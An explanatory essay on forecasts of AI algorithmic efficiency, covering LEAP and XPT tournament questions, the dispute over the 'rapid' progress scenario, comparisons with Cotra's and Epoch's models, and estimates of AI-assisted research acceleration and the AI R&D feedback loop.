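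The forecast of data-center capacity is about physical compute. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, while superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. A forecaster could accept the experts' figure, which implies growth of about 17% a year, and still expect algorithms to improve quickly or slowly.

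A model's programming ability depends on algorithms as well as compute. The median expert expected the best model to score 33% on the hard problems of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2030. Readers would also need the panelists' forecast of the compute used to train that model to work out the efficiency gain they expected.

The later waves have the same limitation. In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, panelists forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Longer training runs, better algorithms and more compute when the AI is used could all bring that date forward. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarian government and restrictions on AI releases, and its published highlights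 contain no efficiency forecast either. The Institute announced that the next wave would cover the benefits of AI.

### A score anyone can check, or a panel of judges

Forecasters like narrow measures such as benchmark scores because anyone can check them, but a score can give a misleading impression of broader progress. Soon after Wave 4 closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, the level the median expert had expected for 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three. The best single score had risen fivefold, while the number of problems solved by at least one model had gone from three to five.

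A narrow measure of efficiency has similar drawbacks. Researchers can count the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, but the count is little help in judging efficiency in language models, and researchers may stop measuring it once they lose interest in the task.

Organisers who want a broader measure need people to judge the result. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used effective compute in a pilot survey about faster AI progress, so it had to define what it meant for models to perform equally well. Text-prediction scores miss the gains from post-training, and METR decided that no single benchmark would allow a faithful comparison either. It therefore told forecasters to imagine a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. If the panel found a new model as valuable as one that would have needed ten times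 its compute with older methods, the efficiency gain would be 10x.

This definition covers the improvements that users care about, but there is no published number to settle the question. Somebody would have to assemble the judges, and they might disagree. A forecaster has to predict the judges' opinion as well as the progress itself, and a dispute over one of LEAP's first questions showed that the two are easy to confuse.

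### The dispute over "rapid" progress

In Wave 1, LEAP panelists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at a wide range of work, and "moderate" lies in between. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow".

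Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the "rapid" scenario. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the experts had answered a different question. Yarrow Bouchard, another forum member, had spotted the problem first. titotal distinguished the probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who would choose it, which was what the survey was about.

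A panelist's probability that progress will be rapid can differ substantially from her probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. In an example based on titotal's, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will pick "rapid". If it doesn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance, because the panel might be wrong. Her probability that the panel will pick "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

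Now suppose she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. She has to give one number for a share that will be either 90% or 20%. If the organisers penalise the square of her error, as titotal reports they do, she should give the probability-weighted average, which is again 36%. If they penalised the size of the error instead, she should answer 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes, so she wouldn't answer 23% under either rule.

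If answers are scored by squared error, a forecaster's best answer is pa + (1 − p)b, where p is the probability they give to rapid progress, a is the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. An answer of 23% could come from someone who thinks p is 23% and expects a unanimous, correct panel, from someone who thinks p is 4% and expects shares of 90% and 20%, or from someone who thinks p is 33% and expects shares of 70% and zero. These cases are simplified to two possible futures, but they show that we can't tell from the 23% average how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

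Many panelists probably didn't reason this way. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what they had to predict. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it. titotal argued that if the white paper mixed up the three questions, respondents probably did too.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the white paper and its forum announcement. The white paper now says the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose "rapid". That wording matches the question, but it doesn't correct the answers of people who thought they were giving a probability.

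The Institute defended the design of the question, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A direct question about the future would then have no agreed answer to score, so the panel's vote provides one. Ezra Karger, one of the white paper's authors, added that it was useful to separate a panelist's own opinion from the group's. A stubborn panelist might call progress "rapid" whatever happened and still predict what everyone else would say. Karger also said that the criticism had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

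titotal accepted that one flawed question out of 18 didn't discredit the survey, but replied that a single number couldn't separate the two opinions. One person might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another might answer 50% because she expects the panel to vote at random. This objection is sound, and Karger's defence doesn't meet it. Scoring the prediction of a vote is reasonable, but the result is evidence about expected votes.

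Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, whereas the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the white paper's authors replied that "best matching" allowed panelists to choose "slow" for any future with less progress, and that some people believed AI had already reached the "slow" scenario. That disagreement is a problem for the question, because people with different views of current AI will also differ about what counts as "slow".

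In Wave 8, the Institute used a clearer format to ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Their answers are therefore probabilities, but they still depend on how much each panelist trusts the others' judgement.

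titotal proposed asking for the panelist's own probability first, even though nobody can score it, and then for a prediction of the panel's verdict. The same pair of questions would suit effective compute. Panelists could give their own estimate of the efficiency gain and then predict the judges' estimate, and a gap between the two numbers would show how much of a forecast was about the judges.

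## The 2022 forecasts of image-classifier training efficiency

The XPT participants forecast algorithmic efficiency itself, unlike the LEAP panelists. In question 48, they estimated the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, would improve over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. The question specified one task, two dates and a published starting point, which avoided most of the ambiguity in a phrase like "algorithmic progress". The answers still varied, partly because some participants were forecasting research while others were forecasting whether anyone would record the results.

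### The starting point: 44x in seven years

The question started from Hernandez and Brown's measurement of a 44-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2019. Efficiency doubled about every 16 months, growing 1.7x (0.23 OOM) a year. To match AlexNet, a network had to include the correct label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images.

The trend is based on six networks, and the gains came irregularly. After GoogLeNet reached 4.3x in 2014, no design that Hernandez and Brown tested did better until 2017, when MobileNet reached 11x and ShuffleNet 21x. A second version of ShuffleNet reached 25x in 2018, and EfficientNet reached 44x in 2019.

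The total is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet's training took 90 passes through the images, but the network had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x. The training schedule mattered even more. As training goes on, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network. With the usual abrupt cuts, many of the later networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at the 31st pass, when the first cut came. Smoothing out the cuts often raised the measured efficiency by another 2x to 4x without meaningfully changing final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also kept the total down by doing little to tune the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly and by leaving out savings from less precise arithmetic.

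The measured doubling time was almost the same, 17 months, for the harder target of matching ResNet-50's accuracy. Translation progressed much faster. After three years, a transformer matched an earlier system with 61x less compute, a doubling of efficiency every six months. So there was already evidence in 2020 that efficiency might improve more slowly in image classification than in other areas.

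Hernandez and Brown declined to say whether the trend would continue. A footnote to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that announced their result, calls credible forecasting "a substantial enterprise" that they would rather avoid. The XPT participants had to make a forecast.

### From 44x to 9,768x

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes one XPT team's extrapolation of the trend. A gain of 44x in seven years implies gains of 44^(4/7), or 8.7x, from 2020 to 2024 and 44^(10/7), or 222x, from 2020 to 2030. Multiplying each by the 44x already achieved gives the team's high forecasts, 382x for 2024 and 9,768x for 2030. The team's other members expected less.

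The calculation implicitly assumes that the 44x figure dates from the end of 2020. Another team noted that it dates from May 2019, so the calculation leaves out a year and a half of progress. A doubling every 16 months from May 2019 gives about 800x by the end of 2024 and 18,000x by the end of 2030. Two forecasters who agree completely about the trend could therefore differ by a factor of two because they start from different dates. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes, the original calculation would have given about 3,900x for 2030 instead of 9,768x.

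The growth between 2024 and 2030 doesn't depend on the starting date. In the team's extrapolation, it is 26x, or 0.23 OOM/year. Hadshar compared this growth, rather than the 2024 and 2030 forecasts themselves, with the rates in other people's models. This avoids the dispute over the starting date, but it also hides real differences between forecasts. Someone who expects 50x in 2024 and 500x in 2030 has the same growth rate as someone who expects 400x and 4,000x.

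### The rates the panel expected

Each participant gave values for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Hadshar took the group's median answer for the 5th percentile at each date and calculated the growth between the two dates, then did the same for the 95th percentile. The table compares the resulting ranges with those from Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model from May 2023 that estimates when AI will transform the economy. The formulas given earlier convert the rates into yearly factors and six-year gains.

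| Source | OOM/year | Yearly factor | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.09 to 0.20 | 1.2x to 1.6x | 3.5x to 16x |
| XPT experts | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4x to 1.7x | 8x to 24x |
| Epoch AI's default, in the post's summary | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6x to 4.5x | 18x to 7,900x |
| Epoch AI's default, in the post's main comparison | 0.35 to 0.75 | 2.2x to 5.6x | 126x to 32,000x |

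The post gives two different ranges for the same Epoch default, 0.35 to 0.75 and 0.21 to 0.65. The first matches the 80% interval that Epoch cites for past progress in computer vision, where its central estimate is 0.4 OOM/year. Hadshar's conclusion that neither XPT range overlaps with Epoch's is true only for the first range. The experts' range overlaps slightly with the second, and the superforecasters' range misses it by only 0.01.

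The participants mostly expected a slowdown. Even the growth rate between the superforecasters' high forecasts, 0.20, is below the past trend of 0.23 that was available to them. In Hadshar's summary of the rationales, forecasts that extended the trend were above the median, while those at or below the median assumed slower growth.

But the expected slowdown explains only a small part of the gap with Epoch. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply about 0.19 OOM/year, which is 0.21 less than Epoch's central estimate of 0.40. If they took 0.23 as the past rate, as the rationales suggest, the expected slowdown accounts for about 0.04 of the gap, and the other 0.17 comes from their lower estimate of past progress. They couldn't have used Epoch's estimate, because it comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, which appeared in December 2022, after the tournament had closed on October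 31.

It is less clear why the two measurements of past progress differ so much, because both concern image classifiers. One likely reason is that Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed at AlexNet's level, and Epoch found that algorithms look less important when the target is easy to reach. If so, a participant could accept both measurements and still answer question 48 with the slower one, because it was about improvement over AlexNet.

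The groups were also small. Hadshar (2023) reports in a companion comparison, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, that 31 or 32 of the 80 superforecasters and 14 to 21 of the 89 experts answered each relevant question. Only five or six of those experts specialised in AI, and about a third worked in other fields covered by the tournament, such as biosecurity or nuclear weapons. The expert range is therefore poor evidence of what machine-learning researchers believed in 2022.

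### Why the median is almost at the top of the range

The superforecasters' range runs from 0.09 to 0.20 OOM/year, but the median forecasts imply 0.19, close to the top. If 0.19 is roughly the median rate, the superforecasters saw about an even chance of growth above it. The range could then be a 90% interval only if they thought nearly all of that chance lay between 0.19 and 0.20.

The cause is the way in which the range was built from separate forecasts for two dates. Write X₂₀₂₄ and X₂₀₃₀ for the gains over AlexNet at each date. The yearly growth between them is

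r = (log₁₀ X₂₀₃₀ − log₁₀ X₂₀₂₄) / 6

Hadshar obtained the top of the range by putting the 95% value for each date into this formula. But the 95% value of a difference does not necessarily equal the difference between two 95% values. The two are equal when a forecaster thinks an outcome at any given percentile in 2024 would be followed by one at the same percentile in 2030. But most forecasters would allow for a fast start and a slow finish, or the reverse.

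Suppose a forecaster's median is 100x for 2024 (90% range 32x to 312x) and 1,380x for 2030 (208x to 9,170x). Growth between her medians is 0.19 OOM/year. Over the six years, the low end of her range grows 6.5x and the high end grows 29x, so Hadshar's method gives a range of 0.135 to 0.245 OOM/year. But if she thinks progress after 2024 won't depend on progress before it, and her uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, her actual 90% range for the growth is 3x to 63x, or 0.08 to 0.30 OOM/year, which is twice as wide. If her forecasts for the two dates had been equally uncertain on that scale, the method would have given a range of zero width.

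This also explains the lopsidedness. Between 2024 and 2030, the superforecasters' typical 5% value rose about 3.5x, their median about 13x and their 95% value about 16x. The low forecasts grew least because they allowed for years of stagnation. The high forecasts were probably already high for 2024. A participant who thought researchers might already have made large gains since 2019 would have put her 95% value for 2024 well above her median, and would have needed only a slightly larger margin for 2030. Her 95% values therefore depend more on when her uncertainty arose than on how fast she thought progress could be.

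Combining different people's answers adds another distortion. Suppose three forecasters expect gains of 100x, 50x and 400x by 2024, and 300x, 1,000x and 2,000x by 2030. The medians are 100x and 1,000x, which suggests growth of 10x between those years. But the forecasters individually expect growth of 3x, 20x and 5x, a median of 5x.

Hadshar warns that the XPT ranges are not directly comparable with Epoch's, although the posts still label them 90% intervals. The finding that they barely overlap is weaker than it looks, because most participants would probably have given a wider range if the organisers had asked for a growth rate, and some of those ranges would have reached well into Epoch's. This problem doesn't affect the gap between the central estimates.

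### Slower research or a neglected leaderboard

The teams' rationales contain more arguments for slow growth than for fast growth, but some of the arguments are about how the organisers would find the answer rather than how much compute a classifier would need.

The clearest example is the public leaderboard where OpenAI had promised to track efficiency records. OpenAI had invited researchers to submit theirs, but one team checked, found no submissions and took this as a possible sign that researchers weren't interested. The leaderboard's online repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020; "SOTA" means "state of the art"), dates from April 2020 and, according to a January 2025 listing, last changed on June 1 of that year. A forecaster who expected the organisers to rely on this leaderboard should have answered about 44x for 2024, even if she thought that a laboratory could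 by then train the classifier with a five-hundredth of AlexNet's compute. If she expected them to search the literature, the lack of submissions should have mattered much less, because researchers can reduce training compute without telling OpenAI.

OpenAI's rules for the leaderboard also allowed no training data except ImageNet images and automatically altered versions of them, so a laboratory could not have set a record by collecting better photographs.

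Some teams argued that both research progress and record-keeping were "lumpy". Hadshar quotes one team whose lowest forecasts came from a member who allowed for long periods with no improvement, and the team added that the reference table was rarely updated. Irregular progress is a better reason for a wide forecast than for a low one. The gap between GoogLeNet and MobileNet shows that long periods without improvement do occur, but a forecaster who predicted stagnation in early 2017 would soon have been wrong, because efficiency rose almost fivefold that year.

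Hard limits are a better reason to expect a slowdown. The team that raised them gave no figures, but Hernandez and Brown's measurements suggest roughly how close the limits might be. EfficientNet reached AlexNet's accuracy in four passes through the images. Going from a 44x efficiency gain to 9,768x would take another 222x. Cutting four passes to one would supply 4x, and the remaining 55x would have to come from using less compute per pass. EfficientNet used half as much compute per pass as AlexNet, and ShuffleNet used 5.5 times less than AlexNet. Even a network that combined EfficientNet's four passes with ShuffleNet's compute per pass would reach only about 120x. Developers could use less compute than one full pass by leaving out images or shrinking them, but they had much less room for improvement than in 2012. This limit is specific to an easy, fixed target, so it gives little reason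 to expect slower progress in language models.

Another team argued that growth of "44X" is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. That figure is a seven-year total, and the yearly rate behind it, 1.7x, is not extraordinary. Hernandez and Brown cite software for a class of planning and scheduling problems that doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, although the head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark. They also cite researcher Katja Grace's warning that people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast. This selection effect is a better reason to expect a lower rate in future, because ImageNet became a standard test partly because of AlexNet's success.

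Several arguments concerned what researchers would work on. Teams thought that developers might care more about accuracy than efficiency, that developers were concentrating on very large models, or that image classifiers would soon be good enough. These arguments are about real efficiency gains, but only in reaching AlexNet's level of performance. A laboratory that finds a more efficient way to train a huge model may never check how quickly the same method would match a classifier from 2012. One team concluded that "no one seems to know" whether progress would stagnate or continue exponentially.

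Forecasters who expected faster progress relied mainly on the trend. One team added that as models grew and compute became scarce, developers would need efficiency to improve accuracy any further. This is a plausible reason to expect efficiency gains in the largest models, where compute is most expensive, but it applies less to a classifier that was already cheap to train. Another team thought that the technology was still young, which supports fast progress in AI generally but is hard to reconcile with a network that already needed only four passes.

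A more specific argument relied on Papers with Code, a website that ranked published models. Some recent models listed there had good accuracy and used far fewer operations than EfficientNet, so large gains might already have happened. But the number of operations per image is an unreliable guide to training compute, because it doesn't account for the number of passes over the training data. ShuffleNet used less than half of EfficientNet's operations per image but needed almost twice the training compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

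Two arguments had little to do with the question. One team suggested that demand for AI that explains its decisions might increase the compute needed, but a classifier can reach 79.1% without explaining its decisions. Another team mentioned quantum computing as a source of extra power and speed, but that would be a hardware gain.

### The same forecast, faster than Cotra's and slower than Epoch's

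Hadshar's companion post compares the XPT answers with a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020. She based the estimate on "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain does over a lifetime. She then forecast when someone could afford that compute, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms.

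| Source | What becomes cheaper to train | Period | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2025–2100 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2x to 1.4x |
| XPT superforecasters, median | AlexNet-level classifier | 2024–2030 | 1.6 years | 1.5x |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level classifier | 2012–2019 | 1.3 years | 1.7x |
| Epoch AI | Image classifiers | Before 2023 | 0.75 years | 2.5x |

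The superforecasters' forecast appears optimistic compared with Cotra's and pessimistic compared with Epoch's. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's trend and deliberately lengthened the halving time. She argued that researchers can tune their methods for a benchmark, but nobody can yet measure the compute needed for transformative AI, so any savings there have to come indirectly. Transformative AI might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She varied the halving time by anchor because an anchor that implies a low compute requirement leaves less room for reducing it. Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

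Hadshar tested how much the difference in tasks might matter. Cotra's shortest halving time is 24 months, and Hadshar guessed that Cotra had adjusted it up from about 14 months, a factor of 1.7. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1.6 years by that factor gives 2.7 years, which is within Cotra's range. This shows that the two forecasts are compatible, but it doesn't independently support either, because the factor comes from Cotra's numbers and both forecasts start from the same trend.

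The forecasts cover different periods as well as different tasks. Halving every 1.6 years from 2025 to 2100 would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 10¹⁴, while halving every 3.5 years would cut it by a factor of about 3 million. The superforecasters predicted only six years of growth, about 13x in total. Someone who expects rapid gains until 2030 and very little afterwards could agree with both the superforecasters and Cotra.

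### What the forecasts did to the timelines

Hadshar ran both models again, replacing the original inputs with XPT forecasts wherever the questions were similar enough. With the median superforecaster inputs, Cotra's model gave a 20% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's own inputs. The implied median date for transformative AI was about 2090, compared with 2050 in Cotra's original report and 2040 in a 2022 update.

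The largest cause of that delay was slower expected growth in spending on the most expensive training run. Cotra expected this spending to double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied 8.4 years. The next largest cause was the price of compute, with a halving time of 2.5 years for Cotra and 4.1 years for the superforecasters. Algorithmic efficiency didn't cause the delay, because the superforecasters expected faster gains than Cotra did. Lengthening their efficiency halving time by the factor of 1.7 made no significant difference to the results.

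Efficiency mattered more in Epoch's Direct Approach, which extrapolates from the relationship between compute and performance instead of using biological anchors. The Hadshar comparison gives these averages over five runs of the model:

| Efficiency and spending inputs | Median year for transformative AI | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 70% |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 49% |
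| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 38% |

Here the superforecasters predicted slower growth than the default in both efficiency and spending, so the two differences reinforced each other. Spending growth had the largest effect, closely followed by efficiency. Epoch's range for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. However, the gap in efficiency is wider at the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 0.29 OOM/year against 0.17 for spending. Their relative effects therefore presumably depend on how growth in each changes over the decades in Epoch's model, as well as on the size of the disagreement.

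The superforecasters would not have endorsed either result. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. With the superforecasters' forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gave about 35% by that date and Epoch's gave 53%. The superforecasters' doubts about transformative AI must therefore have come mostly from something other than their views on efficiency, spending and chip prices.

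## Forecasts of acceleration from AI-assisted research

The XPT teams were mostly forecasting what human researchers would achieve. AI systems now write much of the code at leading laboratories, and the main dispute about the next few years is whether this will make algorithmic efficiency grow faster. Some forecasters expect each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. Others expect a shortage of computing power or of easy discoveries to offset most of the benefit.

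### A small panel on a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study that put the question to eight experts and ten superforecasters. The experts had either done technical research in AI or forecast its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had done research in machine learning. METR warns that the eight experts don't represent AI experts in general.

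Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. When they compared two models, they had to allow about three months for adapting the older model's algorithms to more compute, because without retuning for larger runs, the old methods would look worse than they were. The imaginary expert panel described earlier would judge whether two models performed equally well.

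The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. With so few people, one or two changes of mind could move either median. The written rationales also suggest that participants understood the question differently. Experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this.

### Why it depends on algorithms

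Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster than before. They considered post-training the most likely source of a rapid acceleration. If physical compute keeps growing at the same rate, all of the extra growth has to come from algorithms, so the rate of algorithmic progress has to rise by much more than a factor of three.

Suppose that physical compute grew 5x a year between 2018 and 2024 and algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, so that effective compute grew about 11 million-fold in six years. For effective compute to grow that much again in two years, with physical compute still growing 5x a year, efficiency would have to rise about 456,000-fold, or 675x a year. That is 2.83 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.48, almost six times the old rate. In general, let h be physical compute's share of past growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, which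 is 0.59 in this example. If physical compute keeps growing at the same rate, tripling the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute requires multiplying that of efficiency by (3 − h)/(1 − h).

A forecaster who gives 8% may therefore still expect AI to help researchers a great deal. If efficiency growth doubled on the logarithmic scale, from 3x to 9x a year, effective compute would grow 45x a year instead of 15x. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is only 1.4 times the old rate, so the answer to METR's question would still be no.

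### What evidence would move each group

METR also asked participants what they would expect if AI systems passed certain tests.

| Hypothetical finding | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
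| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

Many participants already expected AI to master RE-Bench by 2027, so they would learn little from a high score. One added that the benchmark didn't seem to test novelty or open-ended planning, which might matter more for speeding up research.

METR concluded that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but superforecasters account for nearly all of the change. A person's overall probability is the average of the probabilities she would give if AI passed the test and if it failed, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. An expert who moves only from 20% to 20.5% must have been almost sure that AI would pass, or must think that passing hardly matters.

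A superforecaster who would move from 8% to 18% if AI passed the test can't have given AI more than a 44% chance of passing, because 0.44 × 18% is already 8%. If she gave it 30%, she should drop to about 3.7% if AI fails. Group medians needn't follow this rule exactly, but it shows that the two groups would converge only if AI passed. Experts who think the test hardly matters would stay near 20% after a failure, so the gap would widen.

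As the last row of the table shows, some superforecasters doubted that progress would triple even if experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They must have expected something other than a shortage of researchers to hold progress back.

### From faster coding to faster progress

The case for acceleration is that AI speeds up coding, so researchers can run more experiments and make more discoveries, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

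Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was already multiplying the rate of algorithmic progress, compared with a world with no post-2022 AI. In late 2024, the median answer from four researchers was 1.15x. Five answers given between November 2024 and March 2025 ranged from 1.05–1.1x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x. The lowest answer came from someone who no longer worked on frontier AI.

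Lifland thought the answers were probably too high. His group's scenario of rapid AI progress, *AI 2027*, put the multiplier at only 1.05x for December 2024 and 1.13x for April 2025. He argued that researchers tend to forget how much less overall progress speeds up than their own work does, since progress also depends on compute and data. Other answers on the form suggested that at least two respondents hadn't distinguished faster research work from faster overall progress, and nobody had talked the question through with them. *AI 2027* also used a later baseline, which lowers the multiplier slightly because a later baseline leaves out less AI.

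A critic replied that cutting a 20% speed-up to 5% after seeing the survey answers might hide a real signal, and asked whether Lifland had chosen the correction in advance. Lifland answered that the group had reached its numbers mostly independently and had probably used the survey as a rough check. He suggested treating the correction as an exponent, which is about 3.7 because 1.05^3.7 ≈ 1.2.

That exponent is reasonable for someone who reported only a labour speed-up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company spends efficiently, using 1% more of an input that makes up a third of its spending raises output by about a third of 1%. A labour speed-up of 1.2x would then multiply research effort by 1.2^(1/3), or about 1.06. But Lifland's adjustment is too large for some of the answers,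 because it corrects for compute a second time if the respondent had already allowed for it.

The next table applies the same exponent to larger speed-ups. It assumes that efficiency starts out growing 3x a year, that this growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year, rises in proportion to research effort, and that physical compute keeps growing 5x a year.

| Labour speed-up | Research effort | Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute, in OOM |
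|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 4x | 1.1 times as fast |
| 4x | 1.6x | 5.7x | 1.2 times as fast |
| 20x | 2.7x | 20x | 1.7 times as fast |
| 200x | 5.8x | about 620x | 3 times as fast |

These figures are rough because they rely on spending shares, which describe the effect of small changes rather than a 200-fold speed-up. The gains will level off well below those in the table if experiments need a fixed amount of compute, but they could be larger if AI also chooses better experiments.

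The labour speed-up itself is also hard to measure. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May, it asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. Someone who can make ten charts in the time one used to take may make all ten, even if only two are worth having. Measuring speed also misses valuable work that was impossible without AI, but METR thinks that on balance it overstates the gain. Respondents put the gain at between 1.4x and 2x.

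By August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to base its forecasts on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated the current uplift at 2x. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them had been less willing to take part. Kokotajlo therefore considered 1.04x a rough lower bound. At the high end, Anthropic's staff had given an average estimate of 4x in an internal survey in April.

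Kokotajlo assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that at about 20x a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Starting from 2x, the uplift reaches 20x after 21 months, in spring 2028, while starting from 1.04x it takes about 44 months, until 2030. The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Judging by the table, even 20x would not be enough for METR's threefold acceleration if coding were all of research labour.

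### Experiments need chips as well as code

AI may write the code for ten experiments in the time a person needs for one, but the laboratory still has to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the chips used for experiments are already busy, faster coding mostly leaves more experiments waiting to run. The paper also cites an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research.

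*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if AI labour became abundant. They thought overall progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but they were very unsure. AI could get more out of the same chips by removing subtle bugs, monitoring every run and stopping unpromising ones early. Some interviewees expected little from this, while others thought it could make a very large difference.

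Small experiments would probably benefit most, because coding makes up most of the effort they require. The interviewees didn't know how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save much more compute in large runs, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments can be an adequate substitute. A researcher who tests such an innovation only at small scale may see a gain of a few percent and drop it.

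### The feedback loop

AI currently does only part of the work of AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered what would happen if AI could do all of it. A laboratory could use each improvement in its algorithms to run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and these researchers would find the next improvement sooner. Progress could then become extremely fast without more chips.

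The argument for acceleration depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to efficiency, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson argue that the evidence on past research allows for a value above 1.

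*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale. Staff and experimental compute have each grown about 3x a year. If efficiency has also grown 3x a year, r is 1. At the 2.1x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found, r would be 0.68 and the loop would fade. At the 10x a year in Epoch AI's review, r would be 2.1 and the loop would accelerate strongly. Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do could therefore still disagree about the loop if they start from different estimates of past progress.

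Eth and Davidson discuss two further obstacles: training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of compute. They argue that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for training runs and experiments, so both could keep getting faster. This would hold if researchers could learn what they needed from runs that reached a fixed level of performance, but the efficiency gains would help much less if they had to keep testing ideas in the largest runs their chips allowed.

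Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* forecasts that even if the feedback loop accelerates at first, r will eventually fall below 1, for example near some physical limit, so that progress follows an S-shaped curve. The acceleration could end much sooner if AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run. If AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of ten, the run still needs 55% of the original compute, a gain of 1.8x. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total gain would be only 2x.

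Better AI also feeds back more slowly through the economy, by raising income that pays for more chips and research. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. A forecaster who expects more income from AI to ease the chip shortage can therefore accept the compute objection for the next year or two but reject it for the following decade.

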